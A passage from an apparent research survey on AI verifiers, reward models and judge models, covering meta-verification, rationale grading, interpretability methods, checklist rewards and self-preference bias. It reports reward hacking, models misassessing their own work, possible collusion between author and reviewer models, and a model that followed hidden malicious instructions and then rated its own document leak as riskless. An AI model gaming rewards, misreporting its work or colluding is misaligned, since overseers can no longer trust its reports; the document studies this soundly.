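The reward doesn't depend on whether the issues the verifier reports are real. Suppose a proof deserves a score of 0 because it assumes what it is meant to prove. A verifier still receives the full reward if it misses this flaw, objects to a valid use of induction, and gives the proof 0.

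The developers therefore added meta-verification, which checks whether the reported issues exist and justify the score. Mathematicians graded a set of the verifier's analyses, and the developers trained a meta-verifier to predict those grades. An analysis gets 0 if all the defects it reports are unreasonable, and 0.5 if only some are. If all of them hold up, it gets 1, or 0.5 if it is badly worded or its score doesn't fit the defects. The verifier's new reward is a product:

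R = R_format × R_score × R_meta,

where R_score is the earlier term 1 − |s′ − s|. If any factor is zero, the whole reward is zero. Applied literally, the grading rules give these rewards for a proof with a fatal error:

| What the verifier does | Reward without meta-verification | Reward with it |
|---|---|---|
| Names the real error, scores 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Names the real error and an invented one, scores 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
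| Names no error, scores 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Names only an invented error, scores 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Finds nothing wrong, scores 1 | 0 | 0 |

A correct but unexplained rejection earns half the reward, which is a compromise between the grounds view and the error-rate view. This also means that a verifier that is sure a proof is fatally flawed, but can't tell where, should name a suspected error only when the suspicion is more likely than not to be right.

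Meta-verification does nothing about missed errors. The meta-verifier is instructed to pass any analysis that reports no defects, even if the proof contains obvious ones. Only the score term penalises a false acceptance.

With the new reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held back from training, and the verifier scored proofs as accurately as before. However, the quality grades came from the same meta-verifier that had supplied the training reward, so some of the improvement may reflect the verifier learning what the meta-verifier accepts. Grades from mathematicians would be stronger evidence.

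The developers used the same idea to train the author model to assess its own work more honestly. When asked to write a proof and assess it, the model tended to call its proof correct even when the verifier easily found faults. They therefore based 76% of its reward on the proof and 24% on an accurate, well-founded self-assessment. A model that writes a worthless proof and correctly explains what is wrong with it earns 0.24, but one that claims the same proof is correct earns nothing.

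### Counting a rejection only when repeated checks confirm it

As the author model improved, its errors became subtler and mathematicians needed longer to label new proofs. The developers of *DeepSeekMath-V2* replaced much of this work with an automatic procedure:

1. The verifier analyses each proof *n* times independently.
2. For every analysis that reports an issue, the meta-verifier makes *m* separate checks. The analysis counts as valid if a majority of them confirm it.
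3. The procedure then looks at the analyses that gave the lowest score. If at least *k* of them are valid, the proof receives that score.
4. If none of the *n* analyses finds a legitimate issue, the proof receives 1.
5. In any other case, the developers discard the proof or send it to experts.

Suppose *n* is 8 and *k* is 2, and each analysis has a 30% chance of finding a proof's one real flaw and getting it confirmed. The procedure labels the proof as flawed about 74% of the time. In another 20% of cases, only one analysis succeeds and the proof is set aside. In the remaining 6%, none succeeds and the proof passes as correct.

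Majority voting also protects against invented defects. If a single check wrongly confirms an invented defect 20% of the time, a majority of five checks will do so about 6% of the time.

Both calculations assume that errors are independent across runs, which is optimistic when every run uses the same model. If the verifier can't recognise a certain kind of error, all eight analyses will miss it, and the faulty proof will enter the training data labelled as sound. The developers relied entirely on this procedure in their last two rounds of training, and report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

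### Comparing a reviewer's reasons with people's

Mathematical work usually either contains an error or doesn't, but many reward models judge ordinary conversation, where people prefer one answer to another for a mixture of reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' reasons for such choices match the ones people give.

The researchers started with pairs of answers that experts had compared and commented on. GPT-5 broke the comments into separate points, leaving out vague remarks, and the researchers kept examples with three to seven points. The model under test chose the better answer and listed five reasons, which a second model matched with the experts' points. Each reason could match only one point, so a broad statement such as "B follows the instructions better" couldn't count as a match for several. *Rationale consistency* is the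 average share of the experts' points that the model's reasons match.

In one example, a user asked for "powerful ads for Tips" with a "count limit 100" and included a phrase about playing one's game in advance to relieve stress. The experts preferred answer B. They noted that A never names the product, adds hashtags and exceeds 100 characters, and that B leaves out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and its smaller sibling o3-mini both chose B. o3 compared the length of the ads with the limit and made three of the experts' four points. o3-mini made none of them. It praised B's emoji and credited its heading, "Under 100 Characters", without checking whether the ads were that short.

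Overall, o3 and o3-mini chose the right answer about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models tested recovered only about 40% of the experts' points.

Wang and colleagues then used the experts' points for training. Their reward is

R = R_rationale × R_outcome,

where R_outcome is 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one. R_rationale is higher when the model recovers more of the points and lists them early. If there are four expert points and the model's first and third reasons match two of them, R_rationale is (1/1 + 2/3) / 4, or about 0.42. If the same matches came fourth and fifth, it would be (1/4 + 2/5) / 4, or about 0.16.

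| | Before training | Trained on verdicts | Trained on verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' points recovered, general tasks | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Experts' points recovered, creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |
| Reasons that praise one answer without comparing it with the other | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse. The model replaced careful checking with vaguer statements, and its verdicts on the training data were just as good.

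The model trained on reasons also gave better verdicts on new and harder comparisons. Its accuracy on JudgeBench, a test of difficult judgements, was 82.0%, compared with 75.7% for the same model trained on verdicts. The researchers also used each version as the reward model when training a chat model. The chat model scored 69.1 on creative writing with the version trained on reasons and 62.0 with the version trained on verdicts.

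Rewarding only the reasons didn't work. The model began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasons, because the reward didn't depend on whether the two agreed.

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a stricter reward, which is 1 if the verdict is right and the rationale captures the main reason in a reference explanation, and 0 otherwise. They call a right verdict with a wrong reason *spurious correctness*. Two reward models with nearly the same accuracy on one benchmark, 74.1% and 74.7%, had spurious-correctness rates of 40% and 59%. A chat model trained with the first kept improving, while one trained with the second got much worse even as its reward rose, presumably because it had learned to produce whatever the reward model scored highly for the wrong reasons.

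Training on verdicts raised one model's spurious-correctness rate from 40.0% to 46.9%, while the stricter reward lowered it to 29.2%. Chat models trained with these two reward models averaged 59.4 and 61.7, respectively, across eight benchmarks. The gain is modest but in the same direction as the results of Wang and colleagues.

### Why agreement is not validity

A reason that matches someone else's isn't necessarily sound. The experts in the advertising example took "count limit 100" to mean 100 characters. If the user meant words, every ad in both answers was short enough, and one of the objections that earned o3 credit was mistaken.

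A sound reason may also fail to match any that the experts gave, so a reviewer that finds a real bug they overlooked gets no credit for it. This can happen often enough to matter, as Farrag's reviewers showed when they found faults in programs that the benchmark had labelled correct.

It is less clear that creative writing has a single set of right reasons to match. Wang and colleagues had three people annotate each of 350 samples and removed those on which the annotators disagreed, which left 207. The remaining samples are more reliable, but they exclude the cases in which reasonable people see a text differently.

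*R-Align* also relies heavily on one model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro. It wrote most of the reference explanations, usually after being told which answer was better, and judged whether other models' rationales matched them. When Lai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, its spurious-correctness rate on the main benchmark was 5.6%, less than half that of the next-best model. Gemini 3 Pro may be the best judge, but its rationales were compared with explanations it had mostly written itself.

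### Decision certificates

One alternative is to check a rationale as an argument, without comparing it with anyone else's. In *Judging the Justification*, Sun and colleagues call the rationale a *decision certificate* and grade it on soundness, coverage and decision support, the three criteria mentioned earlier.

To score *soundness*, the method breaks the rationale into claims, checks each one against its evidence, and records which claims depend on others. No claim can score higher than the weakest claim it depends on. If a reviewer misreads a number but reasons correctly from it, the conclusion still gets a low score.

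For *coverage*, a separate model lists up to six important issues without seeing the rationale, and the method matches them one to one with the reviewer's claims. More important issues count for more, and unsupported claims get little credit.

*Decision support* depends on whether the verified claims are enough to establish the verdict. Suppose a reviewer prefers answer A to answer B, and correctness has a weight of 0.7 and clarity 0.3. Scores on each criterion run from −1 (B is much better) to 1 (A is much better), with 0 meaning a tie. The reviewer's verified claims place the correctness score between 0.2 and 0.6. The reviewer says nothing about clarity, so its score could be anywhere from −1 to 1.

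The method takes the values least favourable to the verdict:

0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × (−1) = −0.16.

The result is negative, so the rationale doesn't establish that A is better. A could be slightly more correct but so much less clear that B is the better answer overall. If the reviewer had shown that the two were equally clear, the minimum would be

0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.14,

and the verdict would hold for every value consistent with the evidence. Leaving out a criterion is therefore different from calling it a tie. The method converts the minimum *B* into a score from 0 to 1 with the formula (1 + *B*) / 2, which gives 0.42 for the incomplete rationale and 0.57 for the complete one.

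This kind of weighing is needed for comparisons and for borderline work, but not for a program that crashes on valid input.

The overall grade is the geometric mean of the three scores, so high scores on two can't easily make up for a very low one on the third. In one example, two rationales supported the correct answer, that light takes about 6.62 hours to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. The rejected answer had divided by 3,600 where it should have multiplied, and arrived at about five minutes. One rationale identified this mistake and scored 0.98. The other scored 0.49. It described the five-minute figure as "factually correct" and supported the 6.62-hour answer mostly for its presentation.

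To train a judge, Sun and colleagues sampled eight judgements of each pair of answers. They always ranked a judgement with the right verdict above one with the wrong verdict. When all eight verdicts were right, they trained the judge to prefer the rationale with the highest grade to the one with the lowest, as long as the two grades were far enough apart. A small Qwen model trained this way scored 52.0% on JudgeBench, compared with 48.3% when trained on verdicts. A pair counted as correct only if the model judged it correctly in both orders.

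The researchers also damaged 2,000 judgements on purpose to see which scores would fall:

| Damage | Soundness | Coverage | Decision support | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented evidence | 90.5% | 24.0% | 19.5% | 89.5% |
| Key issues removed | 30.4% | 64.1% | 47.8% | 67.4% |
| Verdict reversed | 1.0% | 7.0% | 95.5% | 92.0% |

Each figure is the share of damaged judgements that the score detected. The three scores measure different things. The overall grade also fell for 16.5% of judgements when the researchers added a fair point for the losing answer, and for 20.5% when they added true but irrelevant details. Filtering by this grade would therefore reject some honest rationales because they were thorough.

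Coverage is the weakest part of the method. Sun and colleagues found that the issue-listing model caught only 29% of the issues that human annotators listed. A rationale can therefore receive full marks for coverage and still miss most of what a person would have raised. Although the method needs no reference explanations, it still relies on other models' judgement.

In a more direct test, similar to the earlier one of repairing a named defect, Sun and colleagues edited one answer so that an important issue changed. A small Llama model updated its assessment of the issue in 64.5% of cases before training and 88.9% after. The trained model's reasons thus depend more on the work it is reviewing, although the researchers note that these reasons may still not reflect how it reached its verdict.

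### When other models check the accepted arguments

In each of these methods, one AI model decides whether another's reasons are good. Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, examined what happens when outside models check the results again. Their system, Theoria, rewrites an answer as a chain of small steps, each justified by a citation, a calculation or a fact from the problem. AI judges check the steps, and the system either certifies the answer or declines to. Theoria therefore requires a checkable argument to accept work, whereas the grounds view requires one to reject it.

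The researchers ran it three times on 100 difficult science questions, using small open-weight models. It certified 105 of the 300 attempts, and 92 of these (87.6%) matched the answer key. Without certification, the first answers were right 56.3% of the time.

An outside model from the GPT family then read the 105 certified arguments without the answer key. It accepted 71 (67.6%), found an unsupported step in 20 and found an error in 14. A Claude model had read only 57 of the arguments, and other ways of combining the two models' verdicts gave acceptance rates as low as 61.0%. The GPT model rejected 25 arguments whose answers were right.

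Nobody knows how many of these rejections were correct, because no person or proof-checking program examined the arguments. The outside models were also given a shortened version of each argument, so some of the gaps they reported may not exist in the full version. The result still shows that a correct answer is weak evidence that the argument for it is sound.

The choice of outside model mattered a great deal. Three small open models accepted roughly 89–94% of the same arguments. One of them, Qwen3-14B, had also judged the steps inside Theoria, so it was largely approving its own earlier decisions. In the two pairings that the researchers report, the small models agreed on which arguments were bad about as often as chance would predict. Raw agreement would not have shown this, because two checkers that each accept 90% of arguments at random will agree 82% of the time.

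Gupta and colleagues also found a weakness in how Theoria handles objections. If a judge rejects a step because it relies on an unstated assumption, the system can add that assumption to the record as a standard convention and continue. Of the 54 answers certified without added assumptions, 96.3% were right, compared with 78.4% of the 51 that needed them. The second group may have been harder questions, but anyone using a certificate would want to know whether it relied on added assumptions.

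Many of the answers that Theoria recorded as "declined" never reached a judge. In a separate run on 100 problems, 88 finished without a technical error. In 52 of these, the system repeatedly failed to write the argument in the required form. In another 15, the model that writes the steps turned the answer down before judging. Counting these cases as faults found by a judge would badly misread the record.

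Asking a model each question eight times and keeping an answer only if all eight attempts agreed did about as well as Theoria at picking right answers, using a similar amount of generated text. This selected 35 answers, of which 29 (82.9%) were right. The difference from Theoria was 4.8 points, with a 95% interval from −8.2 to 18.5, so we can't tell from this study which method is better. The main advantage of Theoria's step-by-step method is that it also produces an argument, which is useful only if it is sound.

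### Who checks the checker

Adding more layers of checking helps only up to a point, because reviewers can invent defects, checkers can confirm them, and a checker of checkers can make mistakes too. Suppose a reviewer rejects work 100 times, 80 for real defects and 20 for invented ones. A checker removes 80% of the invented defects but wrongly dismisses 10% of the real ones.

| | Real defects kept | Invented defects kept |
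|---|---|---|
| No check | 80 | 20 |
| One check | 72 | 4 |
| Second check with independent errors | 65 | 1 |
| Second check with the same errors | 72 | 4 |

The first check is clearly worthwhile. The second removes three invented defects but also discards seven real ones, even if its errors are independent of the first's. If it makes the same errors as the first, it adds work without changing the results.

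*DeepSeekMath-V2* trains its improved verifier to do meta-verification as well, so a single model can both raise an objection and uphold it. The two tasks are different, but the same mistake about a theorem could affect both.

The chain of checkers has to end in something more trustworthy than another opinion from a similar model. For a program, that can mean running it on the failing input. For mathematics, it can mean using a proof checker such as Lean, although Gupta and colleagues point out that someone must still confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Otherwise, it usually means relying on human judgement. DeepSeek's meta-verifier learned from mathematicians' grades, and Wang and colleagues relied on experts' comments. People need to examine only enough rejections to estimate how often the checker is wrong.

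### Work that has no cheap check

Human judgement is a less reliable final check when experts disagree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by a Claude model. Nobody had carried out the proposed research, so there were no results to compare the scores with.

When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, a second initially agreed only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Some disputes were about whether a technique would work, while others arose because someone had misread the proposal. Agreement was 68% among the revised judgements in which a researcher reported strong confidence.

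The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers agreed with these labels an estimated 77% of the time. The best model in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time, and nearly all the other models scored within the range expected from guessing.

Reviewers this unreliable can still write plausible reasons, and there is no failing input to refute them. But reading the reasons helped Baig and colleagues find one cause of the errors. The models had been instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it. Yet when both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' justifications suggested that this had decided the verdict, compared with 5% when the questions differed. When the researchers removed the question from the prompt, accuracy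 on the same-question pairs rose by 17 points, though the size of the improvement is very uncertain because there were only 18 such pairs.

The models' reasons also showed that, when the prompt included examples of the researchers' past preferences, the models often judged a proposal by whether it used a technique that a particular researcher liked. Rewarding models for matching the experts' verdicts would encourage this shortcut whenever it led to the right choice. Rewarding them for matching the experts' reasons might discourage it, but the experts initially agreed so little that a developer would first have to decide whose reasons to use.

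## Explaining reward models that output only a number

A scalar reward model outputs a score without a reason that anyone could check, so people who want a reason have to infer it afterwards. Some methods explain why one response scored lower than another. Others describe what a model tends to reward across many responses. These are less useful to someone whose work the model has just rejected, because a model that generally marks down long answers may have rejected a particular long answer for a different reason.

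### Why a low score contains no ground

The training formula given at the start of this report comes from the *Bradley–Terry model*, a method from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. If two responses to the same prompt score r₁ and r₂, the model puts the probability that people prefer the first at

P = σ(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))).

Suppose the two responses score 2.3 and 0.8. The difference is 1.5, which gives an 82% probability that the human rater prefers the first. If the rater did prefer the first, the training penalty is −log 0.82, or about 0.20, and the model changes little. If the rater preferred the second, the penalty is 1.70, and training raises the second score relative to the first.

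The reward model learns only from which response the person chose. The training data doesn't record why the other response lost, such as whether it contained a false statement, ignored half the question or insulted the user. Any feature common in winning responses can raise the score, whether or not it makes them better.

Scores can't be compared between models, either. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten reward models the same question and the same possible answers. The average score was 16.6 for one model and −30.4 for another.

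### Splitting the score into named attributes

One early remedy was to build the reward model differently. ArmoRM, which *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) introduced, rates a response on 19 attributes and combines the ratings with learned weights that depend on the prompt:

score = g₁(prompt) × rating₁ + … + g₁₉(prompt) × rating₁₉.

An example with two attributes, helpfulness weighted at 0.4 and correctness at 0.6, shows how this could explain a rejection. Response A gets 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.3 for correctness, for a total score of 0.50. Response B gets 0.6 and 0.7, for a total of 0.66. After weighting, A is 0.08 ahead of B on helpfulness but 0.24 behind on correctness, so its lower correctness explains the rejection.

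That is equivalent to a category code. A's author knows to look for a factual mistake but not where, and the correctness rating is as unexplained as the single score was. The weights do describe the model's general tendencies, at least for a given kind of prompt.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better response. On the benchmark's second version, it now trails a conventional reward model of the same size, 66.5 to 71.8.

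### Editing a response until the verdict changes

Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, explain a reward model's preferences without changing the model. Given a winning and a losing response, a language model picks out the words relevant to one attribute, such as clarity or harmlessness, and uses them to rewrite the winner to be worse or the loser to be better. It repeats this for 15 attributes, and the reward model scores every version. An edit that reverses the preference is a *counterfactual*, and one that doesn't is a *semifactual*. Together they form a *contrastive explanation* of the preference.

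The edits useful to an author model are those that make the losing response win, but the edits tried may not include one. With three small reward models, the researchers found at least one such edit for 85% of comparisons in a set about harmful requests and 98% in a set of ordinary ones, but only 39% in a set with much longer responses.

In one case, a user asked who owned a phone number, and two reward models preferred the response that withheld private information. Editing that response to be less assertive or less appropriate in tone could reverse the first model's preference, while the second model's preference reversed only when the response became less sensitive or less informative. Privacy therefore seemed to have much influence only on the second model's preference.

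Pooling the results over many comparisons shows how often changing each attribute reverses the preference. The edits also revealed some odd preferences. When a user asked about betting on dog fights, one reward model scored a disrespectful version of a refusal higher than the polite original.

However, an editing model asked to remove the emotional tone from an answer may also make other changes, such as tidying the grammar, and either could raise the score. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) therefore rewrites the answer once to remove the tone and again to restore it, then compares the scores of the two rewrites. Both have been through the editor, so its incidental changes should largely cancel out. The comparison estimates the average effect of tone on the score, but does not identify the cause of a particular rejection.

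### Does the explanation predict the next score?

An edit that has reversed a verdict is direct evidence, but a sentence such as "the response lost because it was too vague" is a prediction about edits that nobody has made yet. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested such predictions on three reward models. Each explanation names a behaviour that the higher-scoring response shows more of. An editor then adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower it. The explanation passes only if both scores move as predicted.

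| Source of the explanation | Passed both tests |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o choosing from Jiang and colleagues' attributes | 19–23% |
| GPT-4o in its own words | 35–38% |
| A model trained on the reward model's reactions | 38–48% |

An irrelevant edit would move a score in the right direction about half the time and pass both tests about a quarter of the time. The result in the first row is no better. This comparison may be too harsh, because the procedure also discards explanations that fail to distinguish the two responses, and these may count as failures. Even the best explainer got at least one direction wrong more than half the time. The test is also fairly lenient, since it checks only the direction of each change and doesn't require the verdict to flip.

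The third explainer improved because He and colleagues trained it to favour passing explanations over failing ones. Training it on plausible explanations written by another model had helped much less. A developer who wants explanations of a scalar model should therefore test them against that model's scores, since a fluent explanation may have little to do with those scores.

### Audits that found unintended preferences

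He and colleagues also used their explainer on 50 pairs of responses and identified six ways presentation could sway one reward model's scores, including padding, polished wording and precise-looking statements of uncertainty. For example, an answer that predicts "around 70% accuracy" might score higher if it added a baseless claim of "80–90% confidence".

They then retrained the model on pairs in which the worse response had one of these features. Its score on a test of resistance to such tricks rose from 70.2 to 78.7. Retraining on the same amount of ordinary data raised the score to 76.2, so most of the gain came from more data, although the explanations helped.

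Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, audited five reward models using controlled changes, much like the cue-swap tests described earlier. They paired a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem with a right one, in either a concise version or one nearly three times as long. An older model favoured long answers. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, had the opposite fault and sometimes chose a concise wrong answer over a long right one.

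All five models also penalized expressions of uncertainty. When the right answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Between two wrong answers, they scored the confident one higher. An author model trained with such a reward model will learn to sound certain when it is wrong.

Fein and colleagues partly corrected both faults. They averaged the difference between the model's internal states on hedged and direct answers, and subtracted that direction before the model computed its score. This worked less well on a tendency to agree with users, which seems harder to separate from the rest of what the model has learned.

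Christian and colleagues' *token search* finds the answers a reward model scores highly without requiring a guess about what they might be. The researchers asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. A token is a word or word fragment that a language model treats as a unit, and each vocabulary had between 128,000 and 256,000 of them. One model ranked "love" near the top, and another from the same developer ranked "freedom" first.

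The lowest-ranked items were more worrying. One model scored "homosexuals" below almost everything else, including fragments of computer code. In a second comparison, visitors to a ranking website placed "Black people" around 200th of some 7,500 items, while the reward models placed it around 6,600th on average. The visitors weren't a representative sample, but a gap that large needs explaining. Christian and colleagues suspect that the models learned to give low scores to words for minority groups because those words appear often in the offensive responses that people reject.

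A follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), traced the difference between "love" and "freedom" to the language models that developers had built the reward models from. Reward models based on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, while those based on Meta's Llama favoured words about individual achievement. The difference appeared even when the preference data and training were identical. A low score can therefore reflect a preference that none of the people who compared responses expressed.

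Token search can't explain why a model rejected a particular 500-word answer. It describes general tendencies, and from one-word answers at that.

### Reading the model's internal features

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that re-expresses a model's internal state as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. The hope is that each feature stands for one recognisable idea. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built one into a reward model, so that the score is a plain sum:

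score = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … ,

where z is how strongly a feature is active and w is its learned weight. Anyone with access to the model can list what each feature added to or took from a given score. The weights also show what the model rewards in general. A feature for calculations and programming had a positive weight, for instance, and one for offensive language had a negative weight.

This didn't make the model less accurate. It scored 73.6 on the second version of RewardBench, slightly above the conventional model's 71.8. Changing the weight of one safety feature raised the scores of safe responses to risky questions and hardly affected other scores.

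The sum is exact, but the feature names are guesses that GPT-4o made after reading passages that activated each feature. One feature with a positive weight is labeled "Ethical considerations", but the passages that activated it include "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." An author told that its response lost points on ethics might actually have left out a polite closing line. *SparseRM* (2025) found a similar mixture among the ten features most relevant to truthfulness. Four directly concerned whether a statement was correct, and another concerned jokes and pranks.

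A short explanation also has to leave out most of the active features. With Zhang and colleagues' settings, about 192 of 65,536 features are active for each response in a model whose internal state has 4,096 numbers.

A part of the model that contributes a lot to the score may not be what caused it, either. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) split two models' scores into contributions from 64 internal components, then swapped each component's activity between the preferred and the rejected response and measured how far the score moved. In one case, a component near the end of the model contributed 5.6 points but had almost no effect when swapped, while one at the beginning moved the score by 30 points. Across the components, the two measures had an average rank correlation of −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Nadaf tested only three pairs of responses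 per model, so the exact figures mean little, but the mismatch is a good reason not to treat contributions as causes.

### Contesting a rejection

| Method | Explains one rejection? | Describes general tendencies? | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named attributes | By category only | Yes, through the weights | A model built this way |
| Edits | Yes, if one reverses the verdict | Yes, over many cases | Scores for edited responses |
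| Token search | No | Yes | Scores for every token |
| Sparse autoencoder | Partly, if the labels are right | Yes | The model's internals |

Editing a solution and scoring it again is the most useful method for an outsider, because anyone can repeat the test. Suppose a reward model rejects a correct solution that begins "I'm not entirely sure" in favour of a confident wrong one. If deleting only that phrase makes the correct solution score higher than the wrong one, the test shows that the phrase caused the rejection.

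A successful edit shows what the verdict depended on but, unlike a counterexample, doesn't show whether the work was good. Here the solution was correct, so the author has a strong complaint. If the work were an essay, the reviewer's defenders could reply that hesitancy makes an essay worse.

The author also needs to be able to submit edited versions and see their scores. But an author model with unlimited access could search for whatever raises the score, and padding or false precision might be easier to add than substance. It would be safer for an auditor to run the edits and report the result. Outsiders have neither kind of access to many commercial reward models, and Nadaf notes that tools such as sparse autoencoders can't be used on them.

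On the grounds view, then, none of these methods turns a low score into an adequate reason for rejection. They can show that a score depended on something irrelevant, so they are better suited to overturning rejections than to justifying them.

### Scoring against a written checklist

A developer could instead replace the scalar model with one that checks a response against written criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) has a language model write the criteria for each question and sort them into essential, important and optional items, plus pitfalls to avoid. Each has a weight *w*, which is negative for a pitfall. A second model judges whether each criterion holds (*g* = 1) or not (*g* = 0). In the version that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the score is

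R = [Σ w·g over positive criteria + Σ |w|·(1 − g) over negative criteria] / Σ |w|.

Suppose a patient on blood thinners asks about taking a common painkiller:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns of bleeding | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests a safer painkiller | 3 | No | Yes |
| Is under 100 words | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Tells the patient to stop the blood thinner | −3 | No | Yes |
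| **Score** | | **9/12 = 0.75** | **9/12 = 0.75** |

The checklist gives a specific reason for each answer's score, which anyone can check by reading the answer. A should have suggested an alternative, and B gives dangerous advice. But the two scores are identical, so a training pipeline that keeps only the total would treat a minor omission and a serious hazard alike. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri et al., 2026) raises this problem and proposes estimating quality from the whole pattern of passes and failures, with more weight on criteria that distinguish good responses from bad ones.

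Checklists can also train author models well. *AMARIS* (2026) describes a system that revises its criteria during training. Author models trained this way scored between 1.2 and 3.9 points higher on seven benchmarks than those trained on a single overall score from the same scoring model, even when the scoring model had a reference answer. The overall score came from a language model instructed to give one, not a reward model trained on pairs, so the result doesn't show that checklists beat the Bradley–Terry approach.

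Replacing a scalar reward model with a checklist mainly loses the preferences that nobody wrote down. A scalar model can learn from thousands of comparisons that people dislike a certain kind of summary, even if they can't say why. A checklist can't penalise a fault that none of its criteria covers, and author models may exploit the gap. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) reports that in early experiments, models sometimes wrote an overview of the required response instead of the response itself, apparently because the overview satisfied the criteria.

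Longer checklists leave fewer gaps but take more computation, because a model usually has to judge each criterion. Those judgements can also be wrong, and *Autorubric* (2026) notes that no program can settle them. It is easy to confirm that an answer "fails to warn of bleeding", but "is not clearly written" is still a general complaint, and the author is entitled to ask which sentence was unclear.

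## Favouritism, shared errors and collusion among models

Even with a written checklist, a reviewer may be more lenient with some models' work than with others'. It may also have learned the same mistakes as the author model, and in many pipelines one model both writes and reviews the work.

Suppose a reviewer accepts a function that crashes on an empty list. If this wasn't an ordinary oversight, there are three ways the relationship between the two models could explain it:

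- *Favouritism*: the reviewer would have rejected the same function from an unrelated model.
- *Shared error*: the reviewer would have accepted the function from anyone, because it has the same mistaken belief about empty lists as the author model.
- *Collusion*: the models are coordinating to get the function through, and the reviewer may know that it crashes.

A developer can test for favouritism by showing the reviewer an equally bad function from another model. They can test for a shared error by asking the reviewer to write the function itself and checking whether it makes the same mistake. Showing collusion requires evidence of coordination, such as messages between the models, or leniency that disappears when they can't communicate or recognise each other.

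### Controlling for quality

A model that prefers its own answers may simply write better ones. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, show how much this can distort a measurement. They had four families of older open models judge pairs of answers, 9,312 times in all. No model judged its own answers, only those of a relative. These are the results for two families, where support is the share of comparisons an answer won, with ties counting as half:

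| | Qwen | Yi |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's support for its own family | 62.0% | 49.7% |
| Same judge's average support for the other families | 46.0% | 50.1% |
| Other judges' average support for this family | 54.4% | 42.1% |

Comparing the first and third rows, which holds the answers constant, shows that the Qwen and Yi judges each favour their own family by 7.6 points. Comparing the first two rows instead suggests a bias of 16 points for the Qwen judge and none for the Yi judge, but this is misleading because the other judges also rated Qwen's answers highly and Yi's poorly. The average bias across all four families was 6.7 points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4), and controlling for people's opinions of the answers barely changed the effect.

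The judges may have been responding to familiar text rather than to its author. Each word or word fragment in their own family's answers was about twice as predictable to them, and accounting for this reduced the effect by 61%.

A model that can't answer a question will probably also struggle to judge answers to it, and may pick its own wrong answer by chance. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Judges often voted for that one too, which explained an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. Some judges still showed a real bias. On one set of everyday requests, a small Gemma model voted for its own inferior answers 43.5% of the time, 22.9 percentage points more often than for other models' inferior answers.

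More capable judges can still favour their own work. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared answers that two other models had scored almost equally. Among the 20 models it studied, several of the strongest showed pronounced self-preference. Having judges compare one quality at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, reduced the bias by an average of 31.5%.

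*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that every judge in a test on medical questions ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked that same answer. Hiding the authors' names and using a rubric each did almost nothing to reduce the bias. The cause may be the judge's standards rather than favouritism in the usual sense. A model that thinks medical advice should be cautious will write cautious answers and also rank cautious answers highly, whoever wrote them. Under either explanation, an author model whose standards differ from the judge's is at a disadvantage.

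### Reviewing one's own work in the same conversation

In a cleaner test, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, kept the work identical and changed only how the reviewer saw it. Ten models rated code changes and computer actions. The work appeared either in a new conversation, as something the user had supplied, or in the model's own part of the conversation, as it would when a coding agent checks a task it has just finished.

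Models were more lenient in the second condition, especially with bad work. In a new conversation, a working code change had a 99% chance of scoring higher than a faulty one, but this fell to 89% when the model wrote and rated the change in the same response. In another test, the models had followed malicious instructions hidden in a project's files, and were five times as likely to approve the resulting code in the second condition. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked them.

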